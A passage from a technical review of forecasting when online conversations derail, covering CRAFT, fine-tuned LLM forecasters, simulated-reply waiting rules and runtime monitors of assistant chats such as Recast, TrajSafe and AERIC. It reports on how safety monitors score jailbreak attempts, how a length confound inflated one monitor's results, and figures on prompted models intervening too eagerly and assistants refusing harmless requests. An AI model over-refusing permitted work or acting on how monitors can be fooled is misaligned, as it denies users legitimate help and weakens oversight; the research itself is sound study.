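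The evidence for appeasement is more mixed. Blender's agreeableness and Gemma's despair are consistent with it, but post-training made Qwen and OLMo calmer. Testing the explanation would require varying how strongly training rewarded apology or agreement, and none of these experiments did that.

Imitation of comment threads explains the behaviour of the 2021 Reddit chatbots well. It is a less convincing explanation for current assistants, because post-training can reverse the effect of hostile pretraining data and the models that Ko and Geiping placed in an imaginary forum grew friendlier instead of quarrelling. An insulting reply to an insult doesn't show that a model has learned how threads escalate, since a model that only continues the tone would also reply that way. The pointed question is a better test, because the text is still civil at that point and only a model that has learned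 that such questions lead to hostility should turn hostile.

The missing experiment would vary both pretraining and post-training. Researchers could pretrain an open model in three versions: one with ordinary forum threads, one without the threads that derail, and one with interviews and other dialogue in place of all threads. They would then post-train copies of each version in two ways that differ only in whether the preferred answers apologise and agree more. They would test all the models before and after post-training, using the three kinds of message above and chats long enough for escalation to develop.

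Testing this by pretraining models would take a lot of computing time, since each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. They got most of the benefit of their stories about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of training, so a first experiment could save computing time by adding comment threads only at that stage. Removing threads only at that stage would not work as well, because the model would already have learned from them.

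A fourth version of the model could test whether its cues come from its training data. Researchers would select the training threads so that pointed questions were equally common before attacks and before continued civility. If this version still treated a pointed question as the start of a quarrel, it must have learned the association elsewhere.

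## Building a forecaster of derailment

Developers can train a program on comment threads to predict when a quarrel is coming. The program has to estimate how likely an attack is and decide whether that estimate justifies an alert, two tasks that researchers long treated as one.

### From an estimate to an alert

The estimate $\hat{y}_t$ is the chance of derailment given the conversation up to comment $t$, and it covers an attack at any later point, not just in the next comment. The usual decision rule compares it with a fixed threshold $T$:

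$$g_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The forecaster triggers the first time $g_t$ is 1, and the alert counts for the whole conversation even if the estimate later falls. If the estimate never passes $T$, the forecaster has in effect predicted that the conversation will stay civil.

Suppose researchers test a forecaster on 100 threads that derail and 100 that stay civil, and it raises an alert in 76 of the first group (before the attack) and 34 of the second. Its recall is 76% and its false positive rate is 34%. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 76 out of 110, or 69%. It is right about 76 derailing threads and 66 civil ones, so its accuracy is 71%. When exactly half of the threads derail,

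$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2},$$

so a forecaster can give up some recall for an equal cut in false alarms without any change in accuracy. Precision is much more fragile, because it falls when attacks are rarer than in the test. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that real use would call for a stricter threshold than their balanced collections do.

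The horizon is the average number of comments between the alert and the attack, counting only the attacks that the forecaster caught. A long horizon alone does not make a forecaster good, because a program that raised an alert after every opening comment would have the longest possible horizon and perfect recall, but an accuracy of only 50%.

### Training on the moment before the end

The training labels record whether a conversation ended in an attack, but not when it started heading for one, so a developer has to choose which part of each conversation to pair with the label.

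One option is to cut every conversation at several points and give each piece the conversation's final label. This resembles what the forecaster will have to do later, but it labels a friendly opening "derails" because of something written eight comments later. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried this in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*. On high-quality data, it gave earlier warnings with a small loss in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, but on noisier data performance fell sharply.

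Most developers instead train the model on each conversation up to, but not including, its last comment. In a derailing thread, the next comment is always the attack, so the model learns to recognise conversations that are about to derail. In use, it also has to give an estimate after the second comment, when the attack may be far off. Kim and colleagues argue that this biases forecasters towards existing tension. Threads that nearly derail and then recover make the problem worse, because the model trains only on their calm final state and never learns that the heated moment halfway through didn't lead to an attack.

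Tran and colleagues suggest that forecasters overestimate the risk at such moments, and that developers have to compensate with a high threshold. They chose $T$ separately for each of five training runs of their six best models, using conversations set aside for the purpose. Of the 30 thresholds, 28 were above 0.5, with a mean of 0.65. Without this tuning, the six models were 1.3 to 3.6 points less accurate.

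Tuning clearly matters, but a high threshold can improve accuracy even if every estimate is correct. Suppose that after the first comment, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives every conversation a 0.55 chance of derailing, and that the second comment moves the estimate to 0.9 in half of them and 0.2 in the rest. With $T$ at 0.5, the program raises an alert on every conversation after the first comment and is right 55% of the time. With $T$ at 0.6, it waits for the second comment, then classifies 90% of the first half and 80% of the second correctly, or 85% overall. The higher threshold does better because the program can't withdraw an alert, but if it waits, it can still raise one later. So the high thresholds are weak evidence that the models exaggerate the danger.

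### CRAFT, a forecaster made from a chatbot

In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil adapted a chatbot design to build CRAFT, the first forecaster to update its estimate after every comment. They had only a few thousand labelled conversations, far too few to teach a neural network how people talk to each other. But a program that learns to write the next comment must also learn something about how conversations develop, and this training needs no labels.

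CRAFT has two encoders, networks that turn text into lists of numbers. The first works through a comment word by word, updating its state $h^{\text{enc}}$ at each word $w_m$:

$$h^{\text{enc}}_m = f(h^{\text{enc}}_{m-1}, w_m).$$

Its state after the last word represents the whole comment. The second encoder does the same one level up, taking one comment at a time:

$$h^{\text{con}}_n = f(h^{\text{con}}_{n-1}, h^{\text{enc}}_{M_n}),$$

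where $M_n$ is the number of words in comment $n$. Its state $h^{\text{con}}_n$ represents the conversation so far, including the order of the comments.

The researchers trained CRAFT in two stages. In the first, a third network, the decoder, used $h^{\text{con}}_n$ to generate the next comment. They trained one version of CRAFT this way on a million unlabelled Wikipedia conversations and another on more than 600,000 Reddit conversations. In the second stage, they replaced the decoder with a small three-layer network that turns $h^{\text{con}}_n$ into a number between 0 and 1. They trained this network on the labelled conversations, leaving out the last comment of each, and adjusted the encoders at the same time. When they skipped the first stage, CRAFT did no better than guessing.

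| Version of CRAFT | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Accuracy, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66.5% | 63.4% |
| Comments shuffled in training and testing | 65% | 59.5% |
| Without the second encoder | 64.9% | 57.7% |

The last version bases each estimate on the latest comment alone. On Reddit, the earlier comments and their order clearly help. On Wikipedia, the differences are no more than two points on about 840 test conversations, which could be chance. In another test, the researchers shuffled all the comments before the one that triggered CRAFT's alert. The alert disappeared in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and 12% of the Reddit ones, so CRAFT makes some use of order.

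On average, CRAFT's warnings came three comments before the attack in Wikipedia conversations and four in Reddit ones. Because people on these sites often take hours to reply, more than half of the Wikipedia warnings came at least three hours ahead, and 39% at least twelve. False alarms were a bigger problem, with CRAFT raising an alert in 44.1% of civil Wikipedia conversations and 50.7% of civil Reddit ones.

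### Reading a probability from "Yes" and "No"

Later forecasters start from language models pretrained on far more text than CRAFT was. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa produce a numerical summary of their input, and developers add a layer that turns this summary into a probability of derailment. In Tran and colleagues' tests, these models could take only 512 tokens, so the software cut the oldest comments from longer threads.

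Generative models such as Gemma and Llama need no extra layer. Tran and colleagues gave them instructions to act as a moderator, followed by the conversation and the question whether it would derail "now or at any point in the future". The prompt demands an answer that begins with "Yes" or "No". Before a model produces a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The program takes the scores for those two answers and ignores the rest:

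$$\hat{y}_t = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{no}}}}.$$

If "Yes" scores 2.1 and "No" scores 1.4, the estimate is about 0.67. That would trigger an alert with $T$ at 0.65 but not at 0.7. Fine-tuning on the labelled conversations trains the model to give "Yes" a higher score when an attack is coming.

Earlier papers had tested their forecasters under different rules, some of which assumed that the length of the conversation was known in advance. Tran and colleagues therefore ran 13 forecasters under the same conditions, five times each, on their extended Reddit collection. The table includes eight of them.

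| Forecaster | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon, in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% | 4.7 |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% | 4.2 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 4.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 4.0 |
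| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% | 3.9 |

Gemma2's lead over CRAFT comes entirely from fewer false alarms. CRAFT detected more of the attacks, and detected them earlier, but only because it raised an alert in most conversations, whether or not they led to an attack. Only the four generative models reached 70%, and the differences between them are small. On Wikipedia the gain is smaller, from 64.8% for CRAFT to 69.2% for Gemma2.

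Fine-tuning seems to be worth the effort. Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025) prompted commercial models without further training, sometimes including as many as 200 example conversations, in *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?* On the older, smaller version of the Reddit collection, GPT-4o was 63.7% accurate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.7%. Both detected almost nine in ten attacks, but their precision was below 60%, which on a balanced set means false alarms in about six out of ten civil threads. GPT-4o-mini detected 94.2% of attacks and raised false alarms in roughly 81% of civil threads.

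Olpadkar and colleagues nevertheless describe their best results as state of the art, because they rank models mainly by F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A program that raises an alert for every conversation in a balanced set has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Reddit was only slightly higher, at 68.4%, so F1 is a poor measure of a forecaster's value here. GPT-4o did reach a respectable 68.3% accuracy on Wikipedia, and all of these models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. The researchers also found that the models tended to miss quarrels that began politely and built up slowly, and to flag passionate debates that stayed civil.

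A more recent approach gives the forecaster something to learn from every comment, which the usual labels don't. Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, had a language model label what each comment does, using 50 verbs, such as "complain", plus an "other" category. The labels are meant to capture how a listener would take the comment, so in a heated thread, "Yeah, you're right, you should definitely be able to redefine terms" counts as disagreeing and criticising. The forecaster learns to predict these labels along with derailment but doesn't need them after training, so they add no delay in use. This improved forecasts on three collections, mainly when training data was scarce or came from another site. The labels are rather rough, since on 85 sentences the labelling model's agreement with a manual check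 was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.88 when the researchers merged the verbs into five broad groups.

### Taking an alarm back

A thread in the Reddit collection contains the remark "Your entire premise is a non sequitur", which might well set off an alert. The other user asks what that means and explains his point, and the thread stays civil. If the remark does set off an alert, the forecaster's accuracy is the same whether or not it lowers its estimate after the explanation, because the first alert determines how the thread is scored.

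Tran and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called forecast recovery. A recovery happens when a forecaster triggers but its estimate is back at or below $T$ by the end of the conversation. It is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails after all. With $CR$ correct and $IR$ incorrect recoveries among $N$ test conversations,

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{CR}{N} - \frac{IR}{N}.$$

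They prove that this recovery score equals the accuracy of the final estimate before the last comment minus the usual accuracy, which counts any alert as a prediction of derailment. The two can differ only on conversations where the forecaster recovers. In a correct recovery, the final estimate is right and the any-alert rule is wrong. In an incorrect recovery, the reverse is true. The last column below adds the recovery score to the usual accuracy to give the accuracy of the final estimate.

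| Forecaster | Correct recoveries | Incorrect recoveries | Recovery score | Accuracy, any alert | Accuracy, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 12.0% | 7.1% | +4.9 | 62.8% | 67.7% |
| BERT-large | 7.8% | 7.3% | +0.4 | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemma2 9B | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1% | 5.2% | +2.9 | 70.7% | 73.6% |

CRAFT is the least accurate of the 13 forecasters but has the highest recovery score, because it raises many false alarms and so has more to correct. The score measures how much worse a forecaster does when its first alert is final, so it reveals little about quality unless it is read alongside accuracy. Tran and colleagues suggest that Mistral may suit live tools better than Gemma2 because it recovers better. The final estimates favour Mistral, but by less than a point.

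When Gemma2 saw only the latest comment each time, without the earlier conversation, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7% and its recovery score fell from +1.8 to −4.7. DeBERTaV3-large lost one point of accuracy under the same condition. These forecasters therefore seem to get most of their accuracy from spotting individual comments that look bad, which fits the suspicion that they detect present tension. The earlier comments matter mostly for judging whether the tension has passed.

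Yuan and colleagues handle brief spikes differently, by averaging the estimates over all turns and comparing the average with a threshold. They object that under the any-alert rule, one odd estimate at the second turn is enough to classify a conversation as derailing, even if it looks calm from then on. Averaging favors forecasters that are right early and stay right, but it would be slow for live alerts. A thread with estimates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 averages only 0.48, although a moderator would want to know about the last two comments.

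### Simulating what comes next

Predicting an attack is much harder for language models than detecting one. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) reports that a small model called BART was 95.5% accurate on Wikipedia conversations that included the final comment and 65.4% accurate without it. The paper tries to turn prediction into detection by having a model write the missing comment.

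The forecaster uses a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on real threads, since models with the usual safety training rarely write insults. For each test conversation, the fine-tuned model wrote five possible continuations. A second model judged whether each continuation, together with the real conversation before it, amounted to a derailment, and the majority judgment became the forecast. These forecasts were 71.4% accurate on Wikipedia conversations, compared with 64.5% for a Mistral model trained to predict the outcome directly.

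That 71.4% came from an easier task than Gemma2's 69.2% on the same collection. The program was given every comment except the last and made a single forecast, so it never had to decide whether to wait and couldn't spoil a correct forecast with an earlier false alarm. When the researchers supplied only the first four comments, accuracy fell to between 62% and 65%, depending on the model and method. With two comments it was 54% to 56%, and the Mistral version with simulation did slightly worse than the one without.

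A version of the forecaster that also labelled the tone of each comment scored 93.8% on a second collection. Its threads come from ChangeMyView and are all four comments long. The last comment is either a personal attack or one that the original poster credited with changing their mind. A thread about to end in an attack should be much easier to tell from one about to end in persuasion than from an ordinary civil argument.

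Kim and colleagues tried a similar method under the full rules, where the forecaster must decide after every comment. Averaging the estimates over ten simulated next replies gave 70.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 36.2%, slightly worse than Gemma2 without simulation (70.9% and 34.3% in their runs). A majority vote was no better. Simulated replies were more useful for deciding when to wait, an idea that came from watching people do the task.

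### How people decide

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, nine student volunteers played a game with threads from the Reddit collection. They saw one comment at a time and chose either to reveal the next or to guess that the conversation would derail. They tried to make that guess before the attack appeared, and to read civil threads to the end. After a practice round, each person played two rounds of ten conversations, half of which derailed. The second round used the same conversations as the first, reassigned among the players so that nobody got the same one twice.

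| | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People, first round | 48.9% | 24.4% |
| People, second round | 55.6% | 15.6% |

The best model had a false positive rate of 36.2% on the same 84 conversations. By the second round, people were about as accurate as the model, at roughly 70%. Their false positive rate was less than half the model's, but they missed almost half of the attacks.

With 45 civil games in a round, a false alarm rate of 15.6% means seven false alarms. A 95% interval runs from about 8% to 29%, so the people's rate was very probably lower than the model's, but the exact figure is unreliable. The improvement between rounds is less certain because it amounts to four fewer false alarms. Nine students also can't represent moderators in general.

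Kim and colleagues conclude that people are selectively cautious, holding back when they expect the tension to pass. They report that the model's estimate fell after 61% of its own alerts but after only 24% of people's. People do not seem to simply demand stronger evidence, since the model's estimate averaged 0.61 when they raised an alarm and 0.72 when the model raised one.

That contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because an estimate that has just crossed a high threshold is more likely than most to be too high, and so will tend to fall next time whatever happens in the thread. People raised their alarms without seeing the estimate, so their alarms should show less of this effect even if they had no foresight. A fairer comparison uses only the model's false alarms. The estimate fell after 78.6% of the false alarms that people had avoided by waiting, and after 71.6% of all the model's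 false alarms. This difference is in the same direction, but it is small and based on few cases.

Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, asked researchers in computational social science whether they would intervene as facilitators in short excerpts from online and spoken discussions. These experts also generally preferred not to, while six open language models were "excessively eager" to intervene. The question was broader than forecasting an attack, because facilitators also encourage people and keep them on topic. Still, the eagerness resembles that of the models Olpadkar and colleagues prompted, and trained classifiers were again more reliable than prompted models.

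### A rule for waiting

Kim and colleagues left Gemma2's estimate alone and changed what happens when it passes the threshold. At that point, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B writes ten possible next replies. The forecaster adds each one to the conversation in turn and computes a new estimate. A simulated reply is calm if its estimate doesn't exceed $T$. With $c_t$ as the number of calm replies, the new rule is

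$$g_t^{+} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_t > T \text{ and } c_t \leq 7 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The forecaster therefore withholds the alert only if at least eight of the ten replies are calm. In that case, it repeats the procedure when the next real comment arrives.

The thread about the railway bridge shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and $T$ is 0.6.

| Turn | Comment | Estimate | Calm replies out of 10 | Decision |
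|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ana asks whether Ben has read the footnote | 0.45 | Not needed | Wait |
| 4 | Ben: "You could have fixed it yourself instead of asking again." | 0.66 | 8 | Wait |
| 5 | A third editor suggests giving both dates | 0.48 | Not needed | Wait |
| 6 | Ana asks why Ben always undoes other people's edits | 0.74 | 3 | Alert |
| 7 | Ben calls Ana an idiot | | | |

At turn 4, one simulated reply might be "Fair enough, I'll add the other source", which lowers the estimate to 0.35. Another might be "Typical", which raises it to 0.71. Eight of the ten estimates are at or below 0.6, so the forecaster waits, and the alert goes out one comment before the attack. If one of those eight had been 0.61, the alert would have gone out at turn 4, three comments before the attack. If Ana had accepted the third editor's suggestion, waiting would have avoided a false alarm.

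On the Reddit test set, the rule removed more than a fifth of the false alarms.

| Decision rule | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 3.9 |
| Wait if at least eight replies are calm | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 3.8 |
| Wait at random, about as often | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% | 3.8 |
| Higher fixed threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% | 3.7 |

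In 1,000 civil and 1,000 derailing threads, the rule would prevent 76 false alarms but miss 77 more attacks. Kim and colleagues describe this as a substantial reduction in false positives "without sacrificing forecasting accuracy". That is true, but a moderator who cares more about missed attacks than about false alarms would consider the rule a loss.

The last row of the table is the most important comparison, because raising $T$ alone also reduces false alarms. At the same false positive rate, the higher threshold caught 66.8% of attacks and the waiting rule caught 68.4%. The simulations therefore add 1.6 points of recall, and raising $T$ achieves the rest of the improvement without them. The researchers chose the higher threshold using the test data itself, which gives it a slight unfair advantage. The waiting rule was also 0.6 to 1.1 points more accurate at each of the nine settings they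 tried. The benefit is probably real, but it is small for a method that needs ten generated replies and ten new estimates at every tense moment.

On Wikipedia, the higher threshold was more accurate than the waiting rule (69.5% against 69.2%) and produced fewer false alarms. Kim and colleagues had expected waiting to help little on this collection because it contains few recoveries.

The rule also does not give the program people's judgment. At the strictest setting tested, where two calm replies are enough for the program to wait, its false positive rate fell to 16.8%, close to the volunteers' 15.6%, but its recall fell to 51.3% and its accuracy to 67.2%. The program was tested on a different and much larger set of threads than the volunteers were.

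The simulator is fairly good at predicting the next comment. After the rule held back an alert, the real next comment lowered the estimate 83.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% after the fixed threshold's alerts in general. But it simulates only one comment ahead, and a thread can calm down for one comment and flare up again. In a thread about whether people can understand the Christian God, one user told another that he was adding nothing to the discussion. The estimate reached 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the forecaster held back the alert. The user did rewrite his comment more politely, but ended it with "There, that better?" The estimate fell to 0.47 and then rose only to 0.53, so the forecaster never issued an alert, and moderators removed the next comment.

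One comment earlier in that thread, the estimate was 0.59, just under the threshold, and nine of the ten simulated replies were tense. The rule can only delay alerts, so it did not raise one. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could also raise alerts earlier when simulations point to trouble. That would have caught this attack, but it would probably also have raised a false alarm in the thread about Leonardo DiCaprio's girlfriends. That conversation stayed civil, even though the estimate was also 0.59 after the second comment and all ten simulated replies were tense.

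## Using a forecaster to monitor live assistant chats

The best Reddit forecasters are right about 70% of the time on a test where half the threads derail and all of them come from the forum that supplied the training data. A runtime monitor, a program that checks a chat as it happens and can trigger a response, would lack both advantages, because assistant chats differ from the threads it was trained on and nearly all of them end peacefully.

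### Moving a forecaster to another site

Yuan and colleagues measured how much worse a forecaster performs on an unfamiliar site. They trained it on conversations from Wikipedia, Reddit or GitHub and tested it on all three. The table gives the results for their main model, which learns both to forecast derailment and to label what each comment does.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for derailing and civil threads. It depends on the alert threshold, which the researchers chose on the training site. The ranking score (the area under the precision-recall curve) uses no threshold and is high if derailing threads tend to get higher estimates than civil ones. Guessing gives a macro-F1 of about 50. A random ranking scores 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit but 23 on GitHub, where a smaller share of threads derails.

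| Tested on | Trained on | Macro-F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 62.5 | 66.9 |
| Wikipedia | Reddit | 61.5 | 67.1 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 50.7 | 66.5 |
| Reddit | Reddit | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 51.2 | 62.5 |
| Reddit | GitHub | 34.2 | 57.6 |
| GitHub | GitHub | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 62.9 | 54.2 |
| GitHub | Reddit | 60.4 | 48.4 |

These are averages over training sets of several sizes, some as small as 300 conversations, so a forecaster trained on plenty of data should do somewhat better.

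On Wikipedia, all three forecasters ranked the threads about equally well, but the GitHub forecaster classified them no better than chance with its old threshold. Its macro-F1 on Reddit was even lower, at 34.2. Putting every thread of a balanced collection in the same class scores 33.3, so the GitHub forecaster must have put nearly all the Reddit threads in one class. A developer could fix this by choosing a new threshold using a few hundred labelled conversations from the new site. The drop in ranking quality from Reddit to GitHub is more serious because a new threshold can't fix it.

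Yuan and colleagues also built a version that bases its forecast mainly on what each comment does, such as complaining or criticising, rather than on its wording. It did worse than the main model when tested on the site it was trained on, but better on GitHub after training on Wikipedia (a ranking score of 56.6) or Reddit (53.1). This is encouraging for assistant chats, since many are about code and share little vocabulary with a debate forum.

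*Toxicity Ahead* describes a method designed for GitHub. A language model first summarises how the participants treat each other, leaving out the code and the technical arguments. It then uses only this summary to estimate the chance that the thread will turn toxic. The best version reached an F1 of 0.901 on 159 threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. CRAFT, the 2019 forecaster, scored at most 0.580, below the 0.606 that raising an alert on every thread would have scored. The paper mentions no retraining of CRAFT on GitHub threads, so the change of site may explain as much of the gap as the quality of the summaries does.

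The 0.901 also overstates the method's performance. The model made one forecast per thread, and in toxic threads it did so just before the first toxic comment. The researchers had left out 34 threads where the toxicity came without warning. If the method had missed all of those, its recall would have been 71% instead of 86%. On 308 GitHub threads that another team had collected, F1 was 0.797, with 18 false alarms in 243 civil threads.

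The paper's account of how GitHub threads go wrong is more useful for thinking about assistants. Two researchers marked the comments where each discussion had taken a bad turn but was not yet toxic. Of the marked comments that had a tone label, 43% expressed bitter frustration and 23% impatience, while only 6% contained an insult. The most common trigger was a failing tool, broken code or an error message (23% of threads), followed by technical disagreement (20%) and misunderstanding (17%). The typical thread turned toxic three comments later. On GitHub that often leaves hours to step in, but three chat messages can pass in a minute or two.

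### What has to change for a chat

Tran and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues, and *Toxicity Ahead* all tested forecasters on conversations between people. Their results don't show how accurate the same forecasters would be on conversations with an assistant, because the two kinds of conversation differ in at least four relevant ways.

The forecaster needs a new target event because its Reddit target, a moderator removing a comment, doesn't occur in private chats. Developers could choose an insult from the user, an insult from the assistant, dangerous help from the assistant, or the assistant's agreement with a delusion. Each event needs its own labelled examples, because a forecaster trained to predict insults would miss escalating agreement.

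The speakers' roles also differ. Any participant in a thread may turn on any other, but an assistant's politeness is mostly habit and reveals little about the user's mood. The forecaster's input should therefore label each message as the user's or the assistant's, and its output should include a separate estimate for each speaker. Unlike a forum moderator, the provider also controls one of the two speakers.

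Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm because each turn is another chance for one. The training conversations in Yuan and colleagues' study had a median of five comments, and the researchers kept only the last ten comments of the GitHub threads. Suppose a forecaster has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each turn of a civil conversation, independently of the other turns. It would raise at least one false alarm in about 10% of civil conversations with 5 turns and about 45% of those with 30. An alarm threshold that works for threads could therefore be far too low for long chats.

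The fourth difference is the base rate, since hostility appears in only about one chat in a hundred.

### Monitors built for chats

Some developers have built monitors specifically for chats instead of adapting a thread forecaster. These monitors mostly look for dangerous content rather than hostility, but they also have to judge a conversation before it goes wrong.

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, present Recast, which forecasts when a chat will first become unsafe. After every exchange it estimates the chance that this will happen one, two or three turns later, or not within three turns. If $d_t$ is the number of turns left, the risk score is

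$$R_t = 1 - P(d_t > 3).$$

If the estimates for the next three turns are 10%, 15% and 30%, the score is 0.55, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5. In one example, two users in separate chats discuss how to prevent car theft. The score stays at or below 0.11 for four turns in both chats. It then jumps to 0.85 in one chat as the user begins to ask about stealing a car, and the assistant gives unsafe help one turn later.

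Overall, Recast forecast 88.3% of the failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of the harmless dialogues. Results varied widely around these averages.

| Condition | Failures forecast | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All dialogues | 88.3% | 12.3% |
| Up to 3 turns | 79.4% | 5.3% |
| 8 turns or more | 93.2% | 19.3% |
| Alert threshold of 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% |
| Alert threshold of 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% |
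| Misinformation and hate | 85.3% | 2.4% |
| Privacy violations | 94.3% | 24.6% |

False alarms become more common in longer dialogues, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The dialogues are unusual, however, because half of the 10,000 in the researchers' collection are attempts to get harmful help, and the harmless half includes some that discuss the same sensitive subjects for legitimate reasons.

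It is less clear that forecasting prevents more harm than judging the conversation so far. In a separate test of deliberate attacks on three models, Recast's warnings cut the attacks' success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%, while a safeguard that considers the history but makes no forecast cut it to 45.7%. Combining Recast with an ordinary safety classifier cut it to 40.4%, so the two seem to catch partly different cases.

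Guo and colleagues' monitor, TrajSafe, advises the assistant but doesn't block anything itself. It is a small language model that reads each new user message and either does nothing or adds an instruction to the assistant's input. The instruction can tell the assistant to ask what the user is trying to do, leave out certain details, suggest a safer goal or refuse. Training rewarded the monitor most for staying silent in harmless chats and for stepping in only once or twice in malicious ones.

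| Assistant | Harmful chats, without and with TrajSafe | Harmless chats refused, without and with TrajSafe | Harmless turns with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4%, 9.9% | 8.9%, 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4%, 0.8% | 21.2%, 21.9% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4%, 0.8% | 12.3%, 15.1% | 5.0% |

The monitor gave advice on about one harmless turn in twenty, but the assistants refused few extra requests because most of the advice didn't recommend refusing. The harmless requests also sounded dangerous, so the monitor should step in less often in ordinary use. Training greatly reduced unnecessary advice. When Guo and colleagues had a model do the same job from instructions alone, it gave advice on 94% to 96% of harmless turns, much like the facilitators in Tsirmpas and colleagues' study, which also intervened too often.

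*AERIC* (2026) works inside a single reply. It reads the model's internal activity at each token, while the model is still writing, and computes

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t.$$

Here $f_t$ is a sign that harmful text is about to begin and $c_t$ is evidence that the reply is supportive or calming. The third term, $r_t$, measures how far the reply has moved from safe answers to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The program then smooths the result:

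$$m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}.$$

If $g_t$ has been 0 and then rises to 1 for three tokens, $m_t$ goes to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66. With a threshold of 0.6, a single token at 1 would not raise an alert, but three in a row would.

Without the evidence of support and the third term, the monitor scored a harmful piece of advice higher than a harmless one 69% of the time. Adding the evidence of support raised this to 84%, and the full monitor reached 86%. On a harder set of dialogues, where the danger depends on context, the full monitor reached only 71%. Its great advantage is that it slowed the model by only 2.3%, compared with 79% for a separate guard model that checks the text as it appears. But it requires access to the model's internal activity, which most outside developers who build on a closed model don't have.

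### When a monitor only counts turns

A monitor can get an excellent test score for a useless reason. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) turned each message into a point in space and described each conversation by the shape of the path between its points. A simple classifier used these shapes to predict which of 7,525 attempts to get a model to break its rules would succeed. Its AUROC was 0.991, which means a randomly chosen success had a 99.1% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen failure.

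That figure came almost entirely from conversation length. An attempt ended as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attempts continued to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the classifier's input changed nothing, because the total length of the path also grows with every message. When Ozmen and Majumdar cut the conversations to the same six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The path therefore carries some information, which the researchers could detect even after two turns. But all of these conversations were attacks, so the study doesn't show that the method can tell an attack from an ordinary chat.

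A test of hostility forecasting could go wrong in the same way. If contented users leave after two messages and quarrels last twelve, a program that counts messages will score very well on finished chats, but it would have no basis for a prediction at the second message of a live chat. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal chat lengths. Lin and colleagues took a similar precaution by matching the lengths of their training dialogues.

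### How many alerts would be right

If $\pi$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chats derail. Kim and colleagues' waiting rule, which withholds an alert when simulated replies look calm, had a recall of 68.4% and a false positive rate of 26.7% on Reddit. At those rates, it would raise 68 correct alerts and 2,643 false ones, so about 2.5% of its alerts would be correct. Recast's figures would give 88 correct alerts and 1,218 false ones, or about 7% correct.

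| Share of conversations that go wrong | Waiting rule (Reddit) | Recast | *Toxicity Ahead* (other team's threads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 88% | 92% |
| 10% | 22% | 44% | 56% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The columns report forecasts of different events on different data, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. They do show that when a program with 90% accuracy on a balanced test is put into use, nine in ten of its warnings can be false.

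The 1% is a round number, close to the rates that Zeng et al. and Shao et al. found in real logs. Those rates include people who were hostile from the first message, so chats that start civilly and then turn hostile are probably rarer.

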